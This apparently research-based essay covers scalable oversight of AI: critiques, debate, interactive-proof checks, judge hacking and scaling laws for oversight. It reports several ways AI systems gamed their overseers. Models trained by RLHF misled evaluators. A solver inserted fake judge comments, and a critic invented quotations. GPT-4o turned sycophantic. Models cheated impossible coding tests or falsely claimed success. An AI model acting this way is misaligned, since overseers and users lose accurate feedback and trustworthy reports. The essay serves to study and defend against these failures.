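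Suppose that 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug. A cautious critic flags 7 of these and raises a false alarm about 9 of the 90 sound programs. A more thorough critic flags 9 of the 10, but raises a false alarm about 36 of the sound ones. A good programmer might well prefer the thorough critic, because checking 29 more flagged programs would turn up two more bugs. Someone who simply rejects every flagged program would throw away 27 more sound programs to catch the same two bugs.

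McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT mainly on code with known bugs, so their results provide little evidence about how often its critiques would lead people to reject good code.

### Finding the right error

A critic can also reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. Recchia, who also led the experiments in *Confirmation bias*, built *FindTheFlaws* with Mangat and colleagues (2025) to measure this. It contains long solutions to problems in medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, and experts have marked or described the errors in most of the flawed solutions. A model must say whether a solution is correct and, if it is flawed, describe the error. A second model judges whether that description matches the expert's, which adds some uncertainty to the scores.

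For one part of the collection, experts wrote or revised flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, trying to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who could search the web. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled 95.8% of these solutions as flawed but identified the first error in only 61.8%. In about a third of cases, it rejected a flawed solution without finding what the expert considered the first mistake. An evaluator who checked the model's objection in those cases might find it wrong and approve the flawed solution.

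The model also labelled 44.5% of the correct solutions as flawed. By the break-even formula for the deference baseline, copying its verdicts would be better than accepting every solution only if fewer than about 68% of the solutions were correct.

GPT-4o was nearly as good as o3-mini at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones (70.4% against 75.7%), but it found the first error in only 41.0% of the flawed ones. An accurate verdict is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the critique behind it.

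The updated version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) adds stronger models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table shows how often the best model on each task identified the error that experts had described, alongside other experts' scores on the same task.

| Material | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery, judged sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% |
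| US law, judged sentence by sentence | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban, judged sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% |
| Misleading arguments about code | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |

The expert scores are not all comparable, since the medical score is for a single clinician and the surgery score is for the majority vote of three. Experts may also describe the same solution's problems differently, which lowers their score even if neither is mistaken. Still, the table suggests that on several of these tasks a good model could already point an expert to errors the expert would miss. The best Lojban score had also improved quickly, since every model in the 2025 version had done clearly worse than the human expert. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better.

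The last row covers arguments that are right about whether a program works but wrong about why. Both models and people often missed the mistake. This is a particular concern for overseers, because approving such an argument for its correct conclusion also rewards the bad reasoning, which may produce a wrong conclusion next time.

### Training an AI to write checkable answers

Critiques help people check an answer the AI has already given. Developers can also train the AI to give answers that are easier to check, as Kirchner and colleagues did with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

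The method is a game between a capable model, the prover, and a weaker one, the verifier. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains in two roles: a "helpful" one, rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" one, rewarded for incorrect solutions that do the same. The verifier trains on the new solutions from both roles, and the cycle repeats. As the verifier gets better at detecting incorrect solutions, the helpful prover has to write solutions in which the verifier can see that each step is sound.

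A model trained only on whether its final answers are correct has no such incentive, so its working can become hard to follow without any loss of reward. Recchia and colleagues report that the game made solutions easier to check than training for correctness alone did, but made the model somewhat less accurate. Zhang and colleagues report that human raters under time pressure also found the solutions easier to check.

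Whether this is a good bargain depends on who is checking. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that a user who cannot check a model's working simply believes it. If the model is right 95% of the time, so is the user. Now suppose that a more readable model is right only 92% of the time, but the user can accept 98% of its right answers and catch 60% of its mistakes. The user's accuracy is then

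0.92 × 0.98 + 0.08 × 0.60 ≈ 0.95

The user has done extra work for the same accuracy. A developer might still choose the readable model, because an evaluator who catches 60% of mistakes gives much better training feedback than one who approves everything.

The sneaky prover could also give researchers the kind of persuasively deceptive model that the New York University team lacked. But grade-school mathematics is an easy test. The problems have known answers, so the developers can label solutions as correct or incorrect for the verifier, and most adult raters could solve the problems themselves with more time. The game would be more valuable if it also taught a model to write checkable solutions to problems its evaluators could not solve.

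### Judging one step at a time

Even a clearly written argument may be too long or difficult for one person to check. Factored evaluation divides it among many people, each of whom judges a small part without having to understand the whole. If this worked, a group of non-experts could evaluate an argument that none of them could follow in full.

William Saunders and other researchers tried this in 2020, two years before the work on critiques, by showing each judge only one step of an argument. Zhang and colleagues report that the method could flag some invalid arguments, but judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

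Even experts often disagree about whether a single sentence is flawed. When Recchia and colleagues had two experts review each sentence of AI-written arguments about surgery, the experts agreed only 79.9% of the time. The arguments had about 11 sentences each, so the two experts would typically disagree about two sentences per argument. Non-experts who see one step in isolation are unlikely to be more consistent.

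Combining the judgments is also hard. If one objection is enough to reject an argument, one mistaken judge can get a sound argument rejected. If the majority decides, the judges who saw sound steps will outvote the one who found the fatal flaw. A mistake may also lie between steps that each look reasonable by themselves, for example when a word changes meaning from one step to the next.

### How many checks are enough?

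Zhang and colleagues' *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives one person a series of small checks and calculates how much confidence those checks justify. It adapts interactive proofs from computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier. The verifier can't reproduce the prover's work but can ask for details and check them.

Their main example is an AI that writes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Suppose Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. An organiser who compares these two entries can reject the claim immediately. Accepting the claim would take more work, because the organiser would have to rule out conflicts across the whole schedule.

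The organiser first lists everything that must hold if the schedule has no conflicts, then draws items from the list at random and checks them against fixed records. The AI can't steer the organiser away from a conflict, because it doesn't choose the checks. Let f be the share of possible checks that a false claim would fail. If the organiser makes no mistakes, then

probability that a false claim passes n random checks = (1 − f)ⁿ

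If a false claim must fail a quarter of the possible checks, 11 random checks have about a 96% chance of catching it. If it fails only one in twenty, reaching 95% takes 59 checks.

People also make mistakes, and each extra check is another opportunity to reject a true claim. Let c be the probability that the person performs a check correctly. If the AI always supplies the right information, and in the worst case every mistake counts against the claim, then

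probability that a true claim passes n checks = cⁿ

The next table assumes that the person performs 99% of checks correctly. The middle column gives the number of checks that would catch a false claim at least 95% of the time if the person made no mistakes.

| Share of checks a false claim fails | Random checks needed | Chance that a true claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 11 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 75% |
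| 1 in 20 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5% |

With 59 checks, even this very careful person may reject nearly half of all true claims. Mistakes can also let a false claim through. In the worst case, a badly performed check always passes a false claim, and the probability that the claim passes one check rises from 1 − f to 1 − cf. The number of checks needed in the third row then rises only from 59 to 60, so rejecting true claims is a much bigger problem.

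Random checks are a poor choice when the list of possible checks is short. If there are only twenty, a false claim that fails one in twenty fails exactly one of them. Drawing 59 checks at random would repeat many of them. Doing each check once would certainly include the one that fails, and would give a true claim an 82% chance of passing them all.

Zhang and colleagues find the same thing in their schedule example. Ten sessions produce 100 requirements, and a schedule with a single conflict may break only one of them. An organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly needs 332 random checks to reach the 95% standard. If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest are questions suggested by the conversation, the organiser needs 1,663 in total. Those questions may well reveal a conflict sooner, but nobody can say in advance how likely that is, so they add nothing to the guarantee. If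 the organiser made no mistakes, checking each of the 100 requirements once would show whether the schedule had a conflict.

### Checks that spread an error out

The model is more useful when a small error makes many different checks fail. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose an AI claims that matrix A times matrix B equals matrix C. The checker makes a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times t. The two results always match if the claim is true, but differ at least half the time if even one number in C is wrong. Five such checks, each with a new random column, therefore catch any false claim with a probability of at least about 97%.

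For matrices with 20 rows and 20 columns, five of these checks take 11,700 additions and multiplications, compared with 15,600 for computing the product directly. Zhang and colleagues also assume that a person finds each small check much less taxing than computing the whole product, even with the same arithmetic tool. Under their assumptions, someone who computes the whole product could accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time. Five small checks reduce this limit to 3.3%, but they also lower the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim from 93.8% to 91.1%. If computing the whole product were half as taxing as they assume, it would meet both of their targets on its own.

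Few questions that people ask an AI come with checks like these. The patient with the headache has no complete list of facts to sample from, and no reason to think that bad advice would fail a quarter of the checks they could invent. The participants in *Confirmation bias* who became surer of an AI's answer after finding nothing against it had the same problem, because they did not know f for their search.

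### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations without human participants. A stronger model answered a question and supported its answer, and a weaker model could accept, reject or challenge it. The simulations test whether an answer that stays the same after questioning is more likely to be right. They do not test the guarantees, because the weaker model did not use random checks or calculate a threshold for acceptance.

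On 198 science questions from GPQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 66.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's initially right answers without change, and 14.9% of its initially wrong ones. In Goldman's terms, this is a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, so Haiku's acceptance was fairly good evidence that an answer was right. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it only 6.1% of the time, or 9.1% when they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model.

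The same pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. Haiku accepted 25.0% of the right answers and 32.1% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, still did fairly well on these questions, accepting 73.5% of the right answers and 36.9% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims, and challenged only those it partly understood. Human judges may do the same, but nobody has yet measured how reliably people would perform the checks that the model requires. The researchers propose an experiment comparing one large check with a series of small ones, with the same total time for each.

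## What happens when an AI is trained to win the judge's approval?

In nearly all of the experiments described so far, the judges' verdicts had no effect on the AI, but an overseer's verdicts do change the AI because developers train it on them. This training makes the AI give more of the answers that win approval, including those that win it because of a mistake the judge tends to make. Judge hacking is when an AI learns to win approval by exploiting such mistakes instead of by being right.

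An invented example shows how a judge who does well in an experiment can fail once training begins. Suppose that 60% of an AI's answers are right, and that the judge approves 90% of those. Another 39% are ordinary wrong answers, of which the judge approves 40%. The last 1% are wrong answers of a kind that this judge finds very convincing and approves 99% of the time. They are too rare to make much difference to an experiment. Now suppose that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. After n rounds, the share of each kind is proportional to

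starting share × (approval rate)ⁿ

| Rounds of training | Right answers | Convincing wrong answers | Answers the judge approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 71% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% | 90% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 50 | 34% | 66% | 96% |

Training first removes the ordinary wrong answers, which makes the AI much more accurate. It then mostly replaces right answers with convincing wrong ones, because the judge approves those slightly more often. The judge's ability doesn't change over the 50 rounds. Real training is messier than this formula, but a developer who saw only the last column would think the AI was still improving.

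### People who approved more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One of their models answered two-option questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage to decide which option was right. Another model wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

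The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each time with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people who had judged arguments about such passages. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where anonymous users compare two models' answers. For programming problems, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

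| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely rose. After one kind of training, evaluators did worse than chance at picking the right option. They had not put in less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540).

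In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but failed the evaluator's first test. Running tests is a sensible way to judge code, but here it favoured the worse program. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

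When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, accuracy improved, and the rise in accepted wrong answers was much smaller. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The result for programs is the least certain of the three because it depends on ten evaluators and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

A more serious dispute is about the training, which Wen and colleagues presented as ordinary practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll deny this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found from the code that during training the question-answering model saw only about the first tenth of a typical passage, usually too little to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Under those conditions a model can hardly learn which answer is right,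 but it can still learn to argue more convincingly.

Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common when computing power is limited, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates supervisors who have no time to check it. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages again with the newer model, accuracy was much lower but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human tests or the other two kinds of training.

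This criticism makes the study much weaker evidence about how commercial models turn out, but people still accepted more wrong answers from the models trained this way. A reward model that has never seen the passage is also in much the same position as an overseer who can't check an AI's work. Chandna and colleagues addressed this by supplying the missing facts, but nobody may be able to do that for the overseer of a superhuman system.

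### Users who train the AI they consult

Lay users sometimes oversee an AI without thinking of it as oversight. ChatGPT users can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used these ratings in training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company completed on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers aimed to please the user. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

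The update had added users' ratings as a further reward signal. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Because this was an early assessment and the company had changed several things at once, its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

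Users also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI tried it on a small number of them, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval. If that approval had pushed the model towards flattery, the trial would make the result look like an improvement.

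In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users usually rate advice before they can find out whether it was good, so their ratings contain almost none of the track-record evidence that Goldman valued. For example, the participant who was told to lie down in a dark room might well have given that answer a thumbs-up.

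Lack of expertise was probably only part of the trouble with GPT-4o. Many people can recognise flattery, and some of them like it anyway. An overseer who wants accurate answers therefore has to worry about what evaluators enjoy as well as what they don't know.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate is meant to make judge hacking harder by having an opponent point out flaws the judge would miss, which can work only if the opponent finds them. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through so many steps that nobody, including the AI that wrote it, can locate the faulty one.

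Suppose an AI claims that 8,633 is a prime number. It supports this with four smaller claims: that 8,633 has no divisor from 2 to 25, none from 26 to 50, none from 51 to 75 and none from 76 to 92. These ranges are enough, because if a number above 92 and below 8,633 divided it, so would a number in one of them. The fourth claim is false, because 8,633 is 89 × 97. An opponent with a calculator can find the 89, point to the error and win.

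Now suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes, and the AI splits the possible divisors into a thousand ranges. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal a divisor, and no known method would find one on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. The opponent knows that one of the thousand claims is false, but not which. If it challenges one at random, it will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

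In this example, the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but most subjects have no such test. The opponent might have good reason to doubt a conclusion about medicine or law, yet be able to say only that one of the steps must be wrong. It could say the same about any long argument, including a sound one, so the judge can't treat this as a refutation. An AI trained to win debates would then be rewarded as much for an obfuscated argument as for an honest one.

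In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a reply called prover–estimator debate, which Carro and colleagues mention among the theoretical refinements of debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and does not have to name a false one. The prover must then choose one of these claims and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The two AIs repeat this process with that claim until they reach a question small enough for the judge to answer.

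With the 600-digit number, the estimator could give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. Treated as independent, they would then all be true with a probability of only

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the judge would have no reason to accept that the number is prime. To win, the prover would have to show that the estimate for a particular range was wrong. It can't do this, because it knows no more than the estimator about where the divisor is.

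The prover would have the same difficulty if the number really were prime. A doubt of one in a thousand about each range would add up to a large doubt about the conclusion, which the prover could not remove. The proposal therefore assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. On that assumption, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The prover would have to support the true claim with something other than a list of a thousand ranges, and some true claims may have no stable argument.

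The proof also relies on the judge to answer the small questions correctly. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and colleagues (2026) found that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win.

### Training a solver and a critic together

A proof about ideal players can't establish what real training will do. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained models through debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human evaluator. Reward hacking means earning a reward by exploiting errors in it, and includes judge hacking.

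The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge did not change during training and could solve only about 67% of the problems on its own. It read only the solution in ordinary AI feedback, while in debate it also read a critique by a second copy of the model being trained. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver and the critic split the reward in proportion to their votes. If six votes went to the solver, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

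Ordinary feedback produced the same pattern as the invented example. The reward kept rising, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver began to insert comments written to look like the judge's or the critic's, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

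With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. The researchers also trained a model directly on whether its answers were correct, as an upper limit for comparison.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI feedback | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between ordinary feedback and training on correct answers:

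(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The gain is only about two percentage points. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy did not collapse afterwards. If nobody knows the right answers, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at that point.

### What the critic learned

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long critiques. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players in some way. But a critic with 100 words may not have room to explain a subtle error.

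The limits did not make the critic honest either. It was told to confirm correct solutions but rewarded when the solver lost. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. Some of its objections were to real gaps in the solution, and others were quibbles about the problem's wording. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which the DeepMind researchers discuss, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

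A weaker judge was easier to exploit. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge had achieved without a reply. Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals made almost no difference when labelling answers without training. The DeepMind team also found no benefit from them with the normal judge, so a reply may be useful mainly when the judge can't check the critic alone.

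In another test, the researchers trained a critic that had access to the correct answers and rewarded it for getting the truth across to the judge. The critic quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge, which often remained unpersuaded. The researchers suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. The result is discouraging for any method that uses a knowledgeable AI to inform a less knowledgeable judge.

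Simpler remedies did worse. When the judge compared two solutions at a time, as evaluators usually do in RLHF, hacking began sooner. Telling the solver to write in numbered steps lowered its best accuracy, so asking for a readable format is not enough. Kirchner and colleagues did, however, have some success in training models to write solutions that a weaker model could check. A critic that did not train alongside the solver did the same as or worse than no critic.

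These experiments had no human judges, and mathematics has answers that a computer can check. The judge and the solver are similar models that learned from similar text, so the gap between them may be quite different from the gap between a person and a superhuman AI. The researchers measured only whether the final answer was right, so a solution with bad reasoning and a correct answer counted as a success.

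### Slanted arguments and human judges

People too have biases that training could exploit. Liu and colleagues measured the shift of 8.6 percentage points in an experiment at Brown University with 369 people, who each read one AI debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The researchers had slanted some debates to appeal to one of four known biases, such as a preference for longer arguments, without changing the underlying story. They slanted either the case against the real culprit or the case against the innocent suspect.

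Verdicts moved towards the slanted side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the separate biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant. Only 30% of the people who read a slanted debate could say which side was slanted. These people chose the slanted side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Noticing the slant may have protected them, or they may have been more careful readers to begin with.

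Judges were right 63% of the time when the real culprit's accuser spoke first, and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. This difference is much bigger than the one the slant produced, but there were only four stories, and the speaking order never varied within a story. The two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

An advantage of 8.6 points would matter more in training than in a single debate, because the AI would earn a little extra reward every time it argued that way. But we can't tell from the study how large the effect would become, because the researchers told the AIs to slant their arguments and kept only slanted debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also slanted only one side at a time. In debate training, the two debaters are often copies of the same model, so both might learn to slant, and the effects might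 partly cancel out.

AI judges are also sensitive to the skill of whoever addresses them. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports a test in which 20 models judged legal disputes. The stronger of two AI advocates won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the more uneven contests. This is a reason to keep debaters evenly matched, and may help explain why the DeepMind critic had to train alongside the solver.

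### Juries and other remedies

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking. In the invented example at the start of the section, a single judge approved 99% of the convincing wrong answers. Suppose two more judges each approve only 40% of those answers, and the majority decides. If the judges decide independently, the majority approves the wrong answers about 64% of the time. If each of the three approves 90% of right answers, the majority approves right answers about 97% of the time, so training favours them again. But if the two new judges have the same weakness as the first, the majority approves the wrong answers almost every time, and training still favours the wrong answers.

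Real AI judges tend to share their weaknesses. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of mistaken votes varies in a jury of K judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ. It follows from the formula that such a jury is worth

K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries made up of copies of one small Qwen model had correlations between 0.94 and 0.97 on one test. At 0.95, seven judges are worth about 1.04. The correlation was lower for the more capable MiniMax models, at around 0.7, but seven of those would still be worth only about 1.4 independent judges.

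Using different models as judges does not guarantee independent errors. In *SLMJury*, the best jury of three different models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes. *SLMJury* points out that choosing judges with different weaknesses requires knowing where each one goes wrong, which developers usually don't know in advance.

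Carro and colleagues found that discussion can make a jury of AI judges worse. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This supports using diverse juries, but the researchers did not train an AI against a jury. An AI that needs a majority has an incentive to find arguments that work on most of the judges.

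Developers could also help judges look at the right things. In the detective study, 77% of people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right, compared with 46% of those who gave other explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide. We can't conclude from the detective study that a checklist would work, because people who look for physical evidence may differ in other ways from those who don't.

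Wen and colleagues tried to detect deception without relying on how convincing an answer sounds, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A probe of this kind had been nearly perfect at detecting wrong programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the models that had learned to mislead people through RLHF, it did little better than chance. Those models came from the disputed training setup, but the result still suggests that a detector tested on deception that was deliberately trained in may miss deception that arises in another way.

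After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releasing a model, and to let its testers' doubts block a release even when users' ratings look good. Expert testers are a useful check because their judgments do not come from the ratings used to train the model. But they can catch only faults they can notice. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers themselves may be misled in the same way as their evaluators.

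## Where does the comparison between user and overseer break down?

A developer has many more ways than a lay user to investigate an AI's wrong answers, though those answers can mislead both. Their aims also differ, since a user wants one good answer and an overseer wants an AI that will keep giving good answers to everyone.

### What an overseer can do to the AI

The participant who got the dark-room advice saw only one answer. An overseer could send the model the same message 100 times, then mention the sudden onset and see whether the advice changed. If 70 of the first 100 answers recommended an ambulance and 30 recommended a dark room, the overseer would know that the model was unreliable on this question. A patient would have a 30% chance of getting the wrong advice and no way of knowing that other patients got different advice.

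An overseer can also pay a specialist to spend an afternoon on one answer, examine the model's internal activity, or change what the training rewards. The user of a finished product can do none of this, which makes the user's position harder. Users also depend on the overseer to use these powers well, because they get any mistakes the overseer fails to remove.

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling it 100 times only makes the answer look more reliable. Retraining may also teach the AI to exploit the overseer's mistakes, a risk that a single consultation doesn't carry.

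### Help from outside

A patient who doubts an AI's advice can call a doctor. The overseer of a superhuman system is in a harder position, because there may be nobody who knows better than the system.

The patient's advantage over the overseer could shrink if AI systems become more accurate than doctors, because a patient who asks a doctor would then be checking the AI's answer against a less accurate source. The doctor could still examine the patient, but on questions that depend only on knowledge, the patient would have little more outside help than the overseer.

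A user may also discover a mistake from what happens later, as when a repaired car breaks down again. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) explain why overseers can't rely on this. They examine a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. They argue that in most sciences later work exposes earlier mistakes, but that if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

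### Which mistakes average out

A user bears the full consequences of each answer they misjudge. An overseer's individual misjudgments matter less, because training combines thousands of judgments. Suppose evaluators comparing a right answer with a wrong one each pick the right one 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of 101 evaluators would then be right more than 99.99% of the time. A user with the same ability, deciding alone, would be wrong 30% of the time.

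Now suppose the wrong answer sounds reassuring, so each evaluator picks the right one only 40% of the time. A majority of 101 evaluators would then be right only about 2% of the time. Collecting more judgments makes the result worse because it gives the training a clearer signal in favour of the wrong answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for instance, averaging the judge's eight votes did not stop the solver from exploiting the judge's consistent errors.

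Random mistakes are a bigger problem for the user, while systematic mistakes are a bigger problem for the overseer. A systematic mistake in training also reaches every user of the product.

### Why the AI is wrong

An AI may give a wrong answer because it lacks the knowledge, because its training rewarded agreeable answers, or because it is deliberately misleading people. An AI that lacks the knowledge often answers inconsistently, so asking again in a fresh conversation may expose the problem. A user can guard against an agreeable AI by keeping their own opinion out of the question. Neither check helps against an AI that keeps to a consistent false story.

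Ignorance and agreeableness are probably the main dangers for lay users today. An overseer also has to consider deception by the AI, because approving a deceptive system could be the worst mistake of all. This makes the overseer's position harder, but overseers can set traps that users can't. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The developers knew that any claim of success was false, but a user who unknowingly asks for something impossible wouldn't know that.

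Bowkis and colleagues argue that an AI with no hidden aims could still mislead its overseers, because training on human approval does not remove the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an AI that writes a test for secretly harmful behaviour might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

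### A growing capability gap

These differences also affect what experiments on today's models can tell us about future ones. The experiments mostly use questions with known answers, and capability gaps small enough for experts to score the results. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. AI models of different abilities played four games in which an overseer tries to keep another AI in check. The overseer had to judge a debate, find a hidden flaw in a program, identify the culprit in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis. The researchers gave each model chess-style ratings for each game, so that

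probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Oversight can also be arranged as a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The chain fails if any link fails, so three independent links that each hold 80% of the time give only a 51% chance of success.

The estimated chance of success generally fell as the gap in general ability grew. Engels and colleagues measured that ability by how often people prefer one model's answers to another's, and a gap of 400 points means they would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. At this gap, even with the best number of links, the estimated success rate was 9% to 14% in three of the games and 52% in debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time.

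Greater ability helped the judge more in debates and the attacker more in the programming game. More capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the programming game, the attacker gained more because stronger models more often produced hidden flaws that worked, not because they hid the flaws better.

The exact percentages are not reliable forecasts. The models were told to deceive, the escapes were role-play, and the estimates assume that trends fitted to existing models will continue. No humans acted as overseers. Still, the results suggest that successful oversight at one capability gap is weak evidence of success at a much larger one, and most experiments with human judges have tested only one gap.

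An overseer also has to succeed again with each new system. Engels and colleagues point out that if every attempt has the same probability p of a permanent loss of control, then

probability of still being in control after n attempts = (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% risk each time, this falls to one half after about 69 attempts.

A lay user mostly benefits as the gap between the AI's abilities and their own grows. If the AI is honest and becomes more accurate, accepting its answers works better over time, even if the user understands less of them. But the user can rely on the AI's honesty only if somebody has managed to oversee it, and oversight becomes harder as the gap grows.

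### Judgments on which experts disagree

Sandwiching requires experts who can say which answers are right. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research depends on many judgments for which no such experts exist. They call a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a picture, are still easy to supervise. Others are hard because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They abandoned this belief only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905.

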